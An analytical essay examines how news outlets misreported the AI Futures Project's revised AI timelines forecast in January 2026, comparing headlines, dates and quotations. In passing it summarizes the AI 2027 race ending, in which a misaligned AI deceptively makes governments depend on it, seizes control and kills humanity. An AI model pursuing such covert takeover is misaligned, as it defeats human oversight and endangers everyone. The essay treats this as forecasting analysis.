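The Guardian published its report on 6 January 2026, six days after the announcement of the new model, under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The source for that headline is a correction that AI Futures Project published three weeks later, which also lists faults in the article, including that it presented Lifland's dates as Kokotajlo's. The best other evidence of the article's content is a handful of reports that other outlets ran in the three days after it appeared. These reports share many details and probably drew on the Guardian's.

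### What "delays" suggests

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a set of probabilities over dates, which they revise whenever they learn something relevant. Most newspaper readers would take the word in its everyday sense, which is closer to "schedule", especially after the verb "delays", because people usually speak of delaying flights and product launches, not estimates. They would understand that the destruction of humanity had a set date and that an expert has moved it.

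The difference affects what a reader should expect in the meantime. Kokotajlo's new median for AGI was December 2030, so he still thought it about as likely as not that AGI would arrive by then. He also gave a 9% chance of events running out of control by the end of 2026. A reader who took the headline as a schedule would overlook these earlier risks and expect several years of safety.

The Guardian included the word "possible", which some later headlines omitted. But the word qualifies whether AI will destroy humanity and leaves the timing looking firm. The December update, by contrast, dealt only with timing, gave wide ranges, and did not cover extinction.

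The headline can be defended, because AI can't kill everyone until it is capable of doing so. Someone who believed in the race ending and then forecast a later date for superintelligence would have to forecast a later date for the killing too. How much later depends on how fast AI could build robots, factories and power plants.

People disagree widely about that speed. Kaveh (2026) argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilization would take a long time however clever the AI was, and that an AI could not prepare a coordinated global attack without people noticing. Someone who agrees would learn very little from a new date for superintelligence about when, or whether, humanity will die.

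Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, also complains that extinction scenarios tend to spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. His main example is AI 2027. If he is right, the Guardian's headline was about the part of the story that AI 2027 describes in the least detail.

Marcus had described the forecast this way before the Guardian did. In November, before the group released the new model, he responded to Kokotajlo's post on X by announcing in his newsletter that the "doomsday scenario" had been postponed. But he was writing for his newsletter's readers, while the Guardian is a national newspaper with readers around the world.

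### Headlines set against their articles

The technology site eWeek published its report on 7 January. Under the main headline it ran the line "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". This is very close to the Guardian's headline with synonyms substituted, but eWeek made it worse by replacing "Expert" with "Doomsayer" and dropping "possible".

The article is more accurate than that line, though it starts badly. Its writer, Madeline Clarke, summarized AI 2027 as a scenario in which AI systems seize control and wipe out the human race, then wrote that Kokotajlo was "revisiting that prediction". This presented one of the scenario's two endings as a prediction. Further down, she reported that humanity survives in the other ending, that Kokotajlo had always said AI 2027 was not a prophecy, and that the update gave no date for AI destroying humanity. A reader who finished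 the article would know that the "Doomsayer" had not rethought any timeline for humanity's end.

eWeek's main headline, *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, has a different problem. Slower progress in AI would buy people time. A better calculation would not, because if the April model's dates were too early, the extra years were there all along. Most of the change between the two models came from corrections of this kind.

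In India, NewsBytes ran a similar article under the headline "When will AI destroy humanity?" The question presupposes that AI will destroy humanity, an assumption the Guardian had avoided, and the December update provides no basis for answering it.

In Ireland, TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), also published on 7 January, had a more careful headline than the article beneath it. The headline refers to the arrival of superintelligent AI, which the update did date. "Deadline" is an odd word for a predicted date, since a deadline is a date by which somebody has to finish something, and it implies a schedule just as "delays" does. But a reader who saw only the headline would at least have known which event the update dated.

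The first mistake is in the line beneath, which postpones the "doomer scenario" to 2030. None of the article's new dates is 2030; it puts autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The line may loosely round "the early 2030s", or it may come from Kokotajlo's remark in November that he expected AGI "around 2030". But in the scenario's race ending, AI kills humanity in 2030, so TechCentral.ie gave the original date for doomsday as the new, later one.

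The article also gets the original date wrong. It describes one possible outcome of AI 2027 as the death of humanity "by the mid-2030s", to make room for solar farms and data centres. The motive is roughly right, but the killing in the race ending happens in mid-2030. Because the article gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, a quick reader could conclude that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034 and extinction a year or so later. Neither he nor anyone else in the group had forecast that.

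TechCentral.ie reported that the new forecast set aside the question of when AI might cause human extinction, but like eWeek, it put this well down in the article, after the more frightening material.

Two days later, the technology news site BTW Media covered the same revision without mentioning extinction. *Former OpenAI researcher revises AGI timeline pushing superintelligence hopes into the 2030s* is about AI capabilities throughout, apart from a passing reference to "apocalyptic scenarios", so the revision was evidently newsworthy without a doomsday. "Hopes" is a strange word to use about Kokotajlo, who had said it would be quite bad for humanity if his scenario came true.

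BTW Media did not treat the forecast as a doomsday prediction, but its dates were no better than those in the other reports. It said Kokotajlo expected autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Those were the website's default dates, which were based on Lifland's inputs, and Kokotajlo's own forecast was earlier.

### Signs of a common source

None of these three reports credits the Guardian or quotes the December announcement. TechCentral.ie's article carries the byline "Business AM" instead of a reporter's name, so it may have come from another publication. The details the three reports share are the best evidence that they drew on the same earlier article.

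| Detail | eWeek | TechCentral.ie | BTW Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous coding or AI research moves to the early 2030s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence in about 2034 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doubts about whether the term "AGI" is still useful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The new forecast has no date for extinction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comments from Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos | Yes | Yes | No |
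| OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kokotajlo's remark that progress was "somewhat slower" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mentions of AI 2027 in debates about competition with China | No | Yes | Yes |

Two newsrooms could both have found 2034 on the model's website, but it is much less likely that they independently chose the same two outside experts and the same OpenAI target on the same day. Simple copying between eWeek and TechCentral.ie doesn't explain the overlap well either, since each has material the other lacks. BTW Media came later and could have combined the two, but an earlier article containing all these details would explain the whole table.

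The Guardian's report is the obvious candidate for the source. It came out the day before, its headline has almost the same structure as eWeek's, and AI Futures Project says that it also presented the website's default dates as Kokotajlo's. This isn't proof, because another outlet's article could have come in between. If the Guardian was the source, it probably also reported that the update gave no date for the destruction of humanity, since eWeek and TechCentral.ie both emphasized this. The mismatch between headline and text would then have begun with the Guardian.

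The authors' correction names the Guardian and a few other large outlets. It does not name eWeek, TechCentral.ie or BTW Media, although they made the same mistake about 2034. These three did not credit the Guardian, so their readers would have had no reason to doubt what they had read if they later heard that the Guardian's report was faulty.

### The wrong quotation and the wrong reason

eWeek and BTW Media both quote Kokotajlo as writing that things were going "somewhat slower" than in AI 2027. In eWeek, the quotation comes just after the description of the "recent update", so readers would assume it was part of that update. AI Futures Project dates it to November 2025. It is from the post on X that set off the earlier round of stories about a postponement. BTW Media at least told its readers that the words came from social media, but not that they were older than the forecast they seemed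 to explain.

eWeek also reversed the sentence that follows in Kokotajlo's post. He had written that the authors' timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published the scenario. In eWeek's paraphrase, 2027 was at that time "only a central estimate". A central estimate normally means a median or an average, and Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. Clarke seems to have been trying to tell readers that the authors had never been certain about 2027, which is true. But she credited them with the forecast that Kokotajlo's sentence had denied.

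Placing the older quotation next to the new dates also suggested to readers that the forecasters had moved their dates because AI had slowed down, when they had mostly been correcting their own calculations.

BTW Media added its own explanation, reporting that Kokotajlo and his collaborators had changed their minds in light of evolving evidence and the "jagged" progress of AI systems, which are very good at some tasks and poor at others. In eWeek, critics use the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a passage about why people in general had become more sceptical of early dates for AGI. BTW Media later attributed the critics' argument to the forecasters.

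None of the three reports mentions that Kokotajlo already expected to move his forecast earlier again within months, an expectation that complicates the story of a delay.

### What the outside experts added

The outside experts' objections to AI 2027 were better than those in the headlines, although most were not about the new dates. Malcolm Murray, who contributed to the International AI Safety Report, said in eWeek that the scenario would require AI with far more practical, real-world skills. He also pointed to the "enormous inertia" of institutions, infrastructure and politics. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, similarly said that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures developed over decades.

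Inertia of this sort is only a weak reason to expect coding to be automated later, because that would happen inside AI companies that are eager for it. It is a much stronger reason to doubt what follows in the race ending, where Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the government and then the military within a few months. Murray and Castagna had therefore given reasons to expect a longer gap between superintelligence and any catastrophe. A reporter could have used their arguments to support a headline about a later doomsday, but the authors had changed their forecast for other reasons.

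Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, questioned the term "AGI". He said it made sense when AI could only play chess or Go, but that systems are now quite general "in messy, incomplete ways". This is a fair criticism of much public debate, but it has less force against the December forecast, which defines AGI by comparison with top human experts. The forecast's first milestone, the Automated Coder, does not depend on the term at all. The reports left out those definitions and used phrases such as "fully autonomous coding", so readers could not have known that the forecast had an answer to his criticism.

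OpenAI's target also complicates the news of a delay. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said in October that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he admitted that it might fail completely. That date is more than a year and a half before Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding alone. At least one leading company was therefore still working towards a date close to the one in AI 2027, although a goal is not a forecast and Altman has commercial reasons to sound ambitious. TechCentral.ie garbled the companies' aim as developing "AI-suitable research", so its readers may not have realised that AI would be doing the research itself.

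### Coverage in other languages

The January story does not seem to have spread far beyond English-language media. Searches in German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi and Chinese found no report of the revision by an established outlet. eWeek's German and French editions translate the notices around Clarke's article but leave the article itself in English. The searches may have missed some coverage, but there is no sign of the kind of attention that the original scenario received.

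Almost all the German media had covered AI 2027, from Der Spiegel to a Protestant Sunday paper, according to Schneider's comic essay *AI 2027 dieser Comic ordnet die angebliche KI Apokalypse ein*, which finds the scenario too sweeping. In China, the mainstream media, forum users, bloggers and video makers had all discussed it.

The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore covered AI 2027 in its English edition under the headline *Artificial intelligence will surpass human intelligence by 2027*. The headline has no "might" or "could", but Ricciolini wrote near the start of the article that no one can predict the near future with certainty. There was a similar mismatch between headline and text in the later January coverage. Readers who learned about AI 2027 from headlines like this one, and never saw a report of the revision, had no later date to replace 2027 with.

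## The Independent's "doom timeline" and its retelling by UNILAD Tech

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was published by 7 January 2026, when UNILAD Tech quoted it. The article shares much with the reports in eWeek and elsewhere, including 2034 as the date for superintelligence and Kokotajlo's remark that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, so it may also have drawn on the Guardian. But the Independent also interviewed Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford. The quotation in the headline is his, and the headline continues "expert warns in 'doom timeline'".

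### Two sources in one headline

The AI Futures Project produced the timeline, and Barez, the expert in the headline, is not a member of the group. He heads a laboratory on technical safety governance, according to his Oxford Martin School staff page, *Dr Fazl Barez*. He told the Independent that he did not agree with the timeline in AI 2027, though he thought the project started important discussions about reducing the risks of AI. Most people would wrongly take the headline to mean that he had issued the timeline, or at least given his warning as part of it.

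The article's first sentence uses "as" to link an expert's warning about AI to the revision of a "doom timeline". The article names Barez and reports his disagreement only after describing the scenario, the revision and Marcus's opinion of it. The quotation marks around "doom timeline" suggest that somebody used the phrase, but none of the three people quoted in the article does.

The headline also leaves out a condition. Barez said experts broadly agree that AI "could potentially be the last technology humanity ever builds" "if we don't figure out alignment" (how to give AI the goals people intend) and don't find a way to make it safe. He gave no date or probability, and said both were open questions. His claim is weak enough that even people who doubt the whole idea of an AI takeover could accept it. Without the "if", it becomes a warning about AI in general, and the words "doom timeline"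 next to it make it seem to come with a date.

Barez worried most about a different danger, which he called the "gradual disempowerment of humanity", in which people lose the ability to think and act for themselves as they rely more on AI. An AI that now drafts an email on request might later write it according to its own values, send it and watch the inbox for replies. Such a loss would be hard to put on a timeline because it happens gradually, and Barez thought it hard to put dates even on AI's abilities.

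The race ending of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario, describes a similar dependence. Almost everyone with access to Agent-5 talks to it for hours a day by the end of 2027, and by mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. But Agent-5 encourages this dependence as part of a plan to take control, and needs only a few months. In Barez's example, people hand over one task after another because it is convenient, without any such plan, and they could end up powerless even if every forecast in AI 2027 turned out to be wrong.

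### What the article got right

The Independent wrote that AI 2027 was built around the prediction that 2027 was "the most likely year" for AI to automate coding and take over its own development. That describes a mode well in plain English, and it is close to the wording of the note that Kokotajlo and colleagues had added to the foreword in November. AI Futures Project later found several faults in the article, but it did not accuse the Independent of implying that the authors had been confident about 2027, an accusation it did make against the Guardian.

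The article also says that humanity is destroyed "in one outcome", at the start of the next decade. Both points are correct, and a reader who got that far would not have thought that the authors expected everyone to die in 2027. The Independent reported that the new model had no date for AI dominating humanity.

The article described a scenario in which, by 2030, an all-powerful AI "would have built itself" around the goal of making the world safe for itself, and then a "more drastic possible outcome", in which AI wipes humanity out to make room for its infrastructure. Both belong to the race ending, though a reader could easily take them for AI 2027's two endings. In the race ending, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 in the autumn of 2027 to make the world safe for Agent-4, and the killing in 2030 follows from that goal. Nothing in the article suggests that in the other ending people shut Agent-4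 down and survive.

The Independent's best decision was to quote Kokotajlo's post about his earlier forecast: "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". The newspaper presented the post as an explanation of the December revision, although Kokotajlo wrote it in November. But the quotation still gave readers a reason to doubt any comparison that starts from 2027, including those elsewhere in the article.

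### Dates that do not add up

The article contains four figures about timing. They refer to different events, and they come from different people and different kinds of calculation.

| Figure in the Independent | What it refers to | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, "the most likely year" | Automated coding | The authors' mode in April 2025 |
| "around 2030" | AGI | Kokotajlo's own forecast in November 2025 |
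| "about a three-year delay" | Automated coding | The difference between the group's old and new models |
| 2034 | Superintelligence | One run of the new model with Lifland's inputs |

The Independent gave 2034 as the group's revised prediction for superintelligence and "around 2030" as the prediction of its leader, Kokotajlo, without naming the event he expected then. Readers would naturally assume that both dates were for the same event and that Kokotajlo disagreed with his own group by four years. He did expect AI to advance faster than Lifland did, but part of the gap exists only because superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. AI Futures Project complained that the article presented the website's dates as Kokotajlo's view. The complaint seems a little harsh, since the article did keep the two dates separate, though it never mentioned Lifland.

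The three-year delay is harder to reconcile with the article's own dates. The article applies the delay to "the process" as a whole and, in the same sentence, gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Earlier, it says that superintelligence arrives in 2027 in the original scenario. The gap is seven years, or a little over six if the dates are December 2027 and early 2034.

The number three probably comes from the first version of the group's December announcement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* preserves the original wording, which gives "about 3 years longer timelines to full coding automation" than the previous model. AI Futures Project has since changed this to three to five years. Both figures compare two forecasting models, rather than a model and the scenario, and cover only the automation of coding.

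Kokotajlo's "around 2030" was a date for AGI, and his median for AGI when AI 2027 came out was 2028. Because adding three years to 2027 also gives 2030, someone checking the article's arithmetic could be misled into thinking that the three-year delay is right and 2034 is the mistake.

The group's figures imply a gap of about six or seven years between the scenario and the website. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence nine months later. With Lifland's inputs, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, four and three-quarter years later than in the scenario, and superintelligence two to three years after that. Most of the gap therefore comes from the later date for the superhuman coder, and another one or two years come from slower progress afterwards. The gap is a fair measure of how far the new model's run is from the plot of AI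 2027, but not of how far anybody's expectations moved, because Lifland had never expected to see superintelligence in 2027.

The article's use of the word "model" added to the confusion. According to the line under the headline, a model that predicts when AI could reach superintelligence "has been delayed", but the group had just released it. Further down, "model" can mean the scenario, the forecasting tool or an AI system. The new forecasting model therefore looks like a revised version of the scenario. The group had not retracted its doomsday scenario, which was still online with both its endings, but readers could conclude that it had because the new model gave no date for AI domination.

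### From one version to the next

The Independent quoted Marcus as calling the narrative of AI 2027 "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus used those words only about the step from Agent-2 to Agent-3, which depends on breakthroughs in AI memory and in "neuralese", a way for AI to think without putting its thoughts into words. He complained that AI 2027 never explained how anyone would achieve these breakthroughs. He also called the whole scenario a work of fiction, so the Independent did not misrepresent his general attitude. But in the same post he praised the appendix on timing as thoughtful, with "a decent argument" that superhuman coding could arrive by 2027. The December update revised that estimate, so his opinion of the appendix was more relevant to the news than his opinion of Agent-3.

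Marcus had also made an argument about delays that would have helped readers in January. Each step in AI 2027 depends on the one before, so if AI that is great at research failed to arrive by the end of 2025, everything after it would be delayed. He then tried to show how unlikely the race ending was. If it needs eight separate events, each with a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05^8, or about four in a hundred billion. He chose the 5% for illustration and assumed that the events were independent, which they surely aren't, since unexpectedly fast progress in AI would make several of them more likely at once. The real probability could be far higher, though a long chain of events is still improbable.

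The Independent also published *Expert issues dire AI warning and ‘doom timeline’*, a digest of its article in five bullet points. In the digest, Marcus dismisses "the original timeline" as "pure science fiction". He had mocked one step in the plot, but his remark was recast first as a judgement on the narrative and then as a judgement on the dates.

The digest's headline attributes both the warning and the timeline to a single expert, which the article's headline had only implied. The bullet points distinguish Barez from Kokotajlo and restore the condition Barez attached to his warning. But they contrast him with Marcus and omit his disagreement with the timeline, so he seems to accept it. They also omit the years 2030 and 2034. They reduce Kokotajlo's statement to a paraphrase about AI progressing more slowly than expected, leaving out that his timelines had always been longer than 2027.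 Anyone who read only the digest would think the authors had expected superintelligence in 2027 and that slow progress had proved them wrong.

UNILAD Tech, a technology site run by the British online publisher LADbible Group, published its version on 7 January. It attributed both the timeline and the warning to a single "expert". This left no room for Barez's disagreement with the timeline, which was the most useful thing the Independent had learned by interviewing him. The mistake also gave the forecast an endorsement it did not have, because Barez's warning, which he had carefully kept free of dates, now seemed to come from the person who had set them.

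UNILAD Tech also presented the revision as a new prophecy of doom, so readers couldn't tell that there was an earlier forecast or that the new one gives people more time. The Guardian's headline, though flawed, had at least said that the dates had moved later. Within about a day of the Guardian's report, news that many people would have found mildly reassuring was being presented as another reason for alarm.

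UNILAD Tech's version omits the 2034 date. This omission did its readers less harm, because the date conflicts with Kokotajlo's forecast.

UNILAD Tech accurately reproduced Kokotajlo's statement that his timelines were already longer than 2027 when AI 2027 was published. It used a direct quotation, which a second newsroom can copy without understanding the forecast behind it. eWeek and the Independent's digest both paraphrased the post, and eWeek got this part backwards while the digest left it out. But the quotation did not help UNILAD Tech's readers much, because it corrects a mistaken belief about an earlier forecast, and they were reading about what seemed to be a new one.

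## Inc., the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post: the claim that extinction was predicted for 2027

The American business magazine Inc. stated outright that extinction had been predicted for 2027, which other outlets had only suggested. The first sentence of Sheridan (2026), *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, said that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. The article was out by 19 January 2026, when a blog reposted it. By 27 January the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post had also covered the revised forecast. The Mirror's headline referred to a countdown to the end of humanity, while the Post's presented the revision as a reprieve.

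### The end of the world in April 2027

Sheridan writes that Kokotajlo and several peers "announced" that unchecked AI development would lead to superintelligence by April 2027 "and consequently destroy humanity". Neither claim matches the scenario.

| Event | Inc. | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | By April 2027 | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| End of humanity | By April 2027 | Mid-2030 | Does not happen |

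In the race ending of AI 2027, superintelligence is still eight months away in April 2027, and the killing of humans is more than three years away. Inc. also did not mention that AI 2027 has another ending, in which humanity survives.

In the race ending, two and a half years pass between superintelligence and the killing, an interval that the word "consequently" leaves out. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Lifland why the takeover takes so long. When the scenario came out, Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten that misaligned AI could move against humans "as early as 2030".

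In July 2025 Cityview (2025), a magazine in Des Moines, Iowa, ran a column about AI 2027 under the heading "We will all be dead by 2030". The heading is as alarming as Inc.'s coverage and treats one of the scenario's two endings as a certainty, but unlike Inc. it gives the right year for the deaths in that ending.

Sheridan wrote of "the end of the world" and of AI destroying humanity, which rules out the best defence of Inc.'s headline, that "end humanity" could mean the end of human control. In the race ending, humans lose control at about the end of 2027, and the headline's month would still be wrong. Kokotajlo has himself made a forecast about this kind of loss of control, giving about a 50% chance in November 2020 that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. It is the only entry in AI Futures Project's history of his forecasts that concerns a catastrophe rather than AI's capabilities.

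Sheridan then wrote that the authors "are going back on their predictions", and that Kokotajlo now forecasts superintelligence for 2034 but "doesn't know if and when AI will destroy humanity". The 2034 date came from the website's run with Lifland's inputs. The remark about not knowing was probably based on the accurate point, also made by eWeek, that the update gave no date for extinction. After Inc.'s first sentence, though, it suggests that Kokotajlo once claimed to know the month of human extinction and has since backed down.

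His actual forecasts were easy to find. In September 2025, about four months before Inc. reported that he was abandoning April 2027, he recorded an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Rodriguez introduced him as someone whose median was 2029, and he put the chance of a long plateau in AI progress at 10–20%.

Inc. also changed the meaning of other people's statements. Sheridan presented Altman's admission that OpenAI might miss its target for an automated AI researcher as doubt about whether the company could develop superintelligence, a much harder goal. The article also applied Marcus's phrase "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", originally about a single step in the plot, to "various predictions".

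Sheridan also reported that Vice President Vance had read AI 2027 and later urged Pope Leo XIV to provide international leadership to avoid the outcomes it describes. This is reasonable to mention in an article about the scenario's influence, but next to the April date it implies that the vice president took seriously a document predicting that everyone would be dead within two years of its publication.

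### What Kokotajlo's odds allow

A forecaster can write a story about one future while thinking another more likely, so the plot of AI 2027 does not settle what Kokotajlo believed. His probabilities come closer to doing so. For AGI to kill everyone before the end of 2027, AGI must exist before the end of 2027, and he put the chance of that at only about 40% when the scenario came out. The chance of extinction by AGI in that period can't be higher than the chance of AGI:

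P(extinction by end of 2027) = P(AGI by end of 2027) × P(extinction by end of 2027, given AGI by then) ≤ 0.4

Even if Kokotajlo had been certain that AGI would kill everyone on the day it arrived, he would still have thought humanity would probably see 2028. Under the same assumption, he would have thought extinction by April 2027 even less likely, because AGI would have had eight fewer months to arrive.

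Kokotajlo thinks it likely, but not certain, that AGI will kill everyone, so the real figure must be well below the ceiling. On the American satirical news programme The Daily Show he said, "There's a 70% chance of all humans dead or something similarly bad", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher*. When the interviewer asked him to clarify, he answered "extinction". Sobat attributes the same 70% to him in the introduction to an interview, *No One Is Ready for What's Coming*. The introduction mentions *AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's follow-up scenario, so it dates from the summer of 2026 at the earliest, months after the stories about a postponed doomsday.

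His figure for extinction alone may be somewhat lower than 70%, because "something similarly bad" could include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose any say over their future. His one-word clarification, however, suggests that he mainly means death. Either way, he thinks AI will more likely than not end in catastrophe, and Inc. was right to present him as deeply worried about extinction.

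If he held a similar view in April 2025, a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 multiplied by a 70% chance of catastrophe gives 28%. This assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Someone who thinks an early arrival is more dangerous, because it leaves less time to prepare, might use 90% instead of 70% and get 36%.

But the 28% covers catastrophes that begin with AGI by the end of 2027 and kill people in any later year, including 2030. To find the chance that everyone is dead by the end of 2027, a forecaster must also estimate how often the deaths would follow within months. If they did so in one case out of ten, to take an illustrative figure, the chance would be 2.8%. Even one in ten seems high compared with a scenario in which the AIs wait two and a half years.

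Kokotajlo could therefore have believed both that AI will probably kill everyone and that it will almost certainly not do so in 2027. Inc. conflated these two beliefs. If April 2027 passes quietly, readers who remember Inc.'s version may think his prediction failed and take his 70% estimate less seriously, although what happens that month has no bearing on it.

### Why later dates did not make the forecasters much more hopeful

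A later date for AGI might lower the risk, since it gives people longer to learn how to control AI and governments longer to respond. A reader commenting on the correction that AI Futures Project published on 27 January 2026 asked how the forecasters' "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe, had changed over the period.

One forecaster replied that they followed that number less closely than the dates or the speed of AI progress. In their view, the news about governance over the past few years had mostly been bad and the technical news good on average, and the two roughly cancelled out. AGI was going to be built more hastily, by less competent people and with less room for error than the forecaster had expected in 2022. But researchers had made steady progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, and there seemed to be a decent chance of building an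 honest AI, roughly as able as a human alignment researcher, that could help solve the rest of the problem in time.

That hope separates the group from some other people who worry about extinction. Another reader contrasted it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. In the reader's summary, MIRI sees a catch-22 in asking AI to solve alignment, presumably because people would first need an AI they could trust with the work. The AI Futures Project is less pessimistic because it thinks automated researchers might get alignment started. The forecaster called this summary reasonable.

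These considerations are about how carefully companies build AGI and whether the technical work succeeds. They depend little on whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2030. On this view, a reader who learned in January that the date had moved back by a few years learned little about how likely the catastrophe was.

### The Daily Mirror's countdown

The Daily Mirror, a British tabloid, ran the headline "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". It announced a new date for extinction, whereas Inc. had gotten an old date wrong. According to AI Futures Project, the Mirror took its new dates from the website's default run, which had no date for the end of humanity.

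"Exactly" is the least defensible word in the headline, because Kokotajlo's January forecast was spread over decades. "Reveals" is also odd, since the group had put the dates on a public website where anyone could change the inputs and see how much the dates moved.

The headline also treats extinction as certain, though Kokotajlo's 70% estimate leaves a 30% chance that it never happens. Because of that 30%, the date by which he would consider extinction as likely as not is later than his median date for AGI, which in January was December 2030. If AGI killed everyone at once in 70% of cases, regardless of when it arrived, the chance of extinction by December 2030 would be half of 70%, or 35%. It would reach 50% only once the chance of AGI having arrived had risen to about 71% (0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71). Any delay between AGI and extinction would make the 50% date later still.

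To turn Kokotajlo's beliefs into a single date for extinction, a newspaper would need his whole distribution for AGI, his estimate of the risk and a guess at how long the AIs would wait before acting. His date for AGI or superintelligence would not be enough. The result would be a median with many years of uncertainty on either side, far from "exactly how long is left".

### The Washington Post's "few more years"

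The Washington Post's headline, "The world has a few more years", is gentler and may have been meant as a joke. It resembles Douthat's joke in May 2025 about "an extra year of human civilization".

The correction suggests that the Post had better information than the other newspapers. Like them, it treated the website's default dates as Kokotajlo's. But AI Futures Project says the Post also used the new medians he had posted on X, and doesn't say this of any other outlet. The Post's readers therefore seem to have had a chance to see what he expected in January. The group objects that the Post compared those medians with 2027, which had been his most likely year, not his median.

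Starting from the wrong year added a year to the apparent change in Kokotajlo's view. His median was 2028 when AI 2027 came out, and the AI Futures Project treats old forecasts that give only a year as falling in the middle of that year. December 2030 is about two and a half years after mid-2028, but about three and a half years after mid-2027.

The headline's "a few more years" roughly describes how far the two men's expectations for AGI had moved since April 2025. It fits the correct figure of two and a half years, and it also fits Lifland, whose median moved from 2031 to January 2035, or about three and a half years by the same reckoning. But the headline also wrongly implies that the world will be safe for that long, much as the Guardian's "delays" did.

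## The authors' correction of 27 January 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead replied to the coverage on the AI Futures Project blog on 27 January 2026, three weeks after the Guardian's report. They wrote that they were glad people were discussing AI timelines, but that the articles contained "substantial errors" and readers should not assume the reports matched anything the group had written or believed. They named five articles, in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc., the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. Some copies of the correction omit the Washington Post from that list but still include criticism of it by name further down.

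The authors also restated two views they had held since April 2025. They expected somebody to build AGI and superintelligence eventually, perhaps soon enough that people should prepare now, and they could not confidently name the year.

### Three complaints about five articles

AI Futures Project sorted the errors into three kinds and noted which outlets had made each.

| Outlet | Implied the authors were confident about 2027 | Compared an old mode with a new median or median-parameter run | Presented Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's |
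|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Independent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Washington Post | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inc. | Yes | No | No |

The middle column covers two slightly different mistakes. All four outlets compared 2027, which had been a mode, with the dates from the website's single run. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians, a smaller mistake because both figures were his own.

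The authors accuse Inc. only of implying that they were confident, although it had told its readers that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. They could also have accused it of mixing up the two forecasters, since Sheridan gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's date for superintelligence. The table therefore records only what the authors complained about, and some outlets marked "No" did make the error in question.

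None of the authors' complaints concerns extinction. When they object to the implied confidence about 2027, they list the superhuman coder, AGI and superintelligence as the milestones. They reprint headlines about the "destruction" and the "terrifying end" of humanity without pointing out that the killing in AI 2027 happens in 2030, in only one of its two endings, or that the December model has no date for it. In a footnote they explain that they concentrated on timelines because the articles had, which is true of much of the text under the headlines but not of the headlines themselves. Someone who had read Inc. and then the correction would learn that the authors were unsure about 2027, but might still think they had tentatively expected everyone to die that year.

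### Comparing like with like

Measuring how far a forecaster's view has moved requires comparing that person's forecasts of the same event at two dates, summarized in the same way. The authors used the median date for AGI because they have the most records of it.

On the authors' mid-year convention, "2028" counts as 2028.5, while December 2030 is 2030.95. The changes since April 2025 are then:

Kokotajlo: 2030.95 − 2028.5 = 2.45 years

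Lifland: 2035.0 − 2031.5 = 3.5 years

The convention could be wrong by up to half a year in either direction. If Kokotajlo meant the start of 2028, he moved his forecast by almost three years, and if he meant the end, by just under two. Lifland moved his by three to four years. Both moved by much less than the seven years, from 2027 to 2034, that the newspapers' dates implied.

Changing one part of the comparison at a time can turn Kokotajlo's two and a half years into the newspapers' seven. The calculation below uses Lifland's own median for superintelligence, which he told AXRP was probably 2036, and treats any year given without a month as the middle of that year.

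| Step | Effect | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's AGI median, April 2025 to January 2026 | | 2.45 years |
| Start from his most likely year (2027), not his median | +1 year | 3.45 years |
| End with Lifland's AGI median, not Kokotajlo's | +4.05 years | 7.5 years |
| End with Lifland's median for superintelligence, not AGI | +1.5 years | 9 years |
| End with the website's single run (2034), not Lifland's own median | −2 years | 7 years |

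The swap of Lifland for Kokotajlo is by far the largest step in this order, though a different order would change the sizes of some steps. Confusing the mode with the median, the subject of much of the argument about AI 2027, accounts for one year. The last step, using the single run, shortens the reported delay because that run reached superintelligence sooner than Lifland expected. This offset part of the error from the other substitutions. A newspaper that had mixed up the two men but used Lifland's actual forecast would have reported a nine-year delay.

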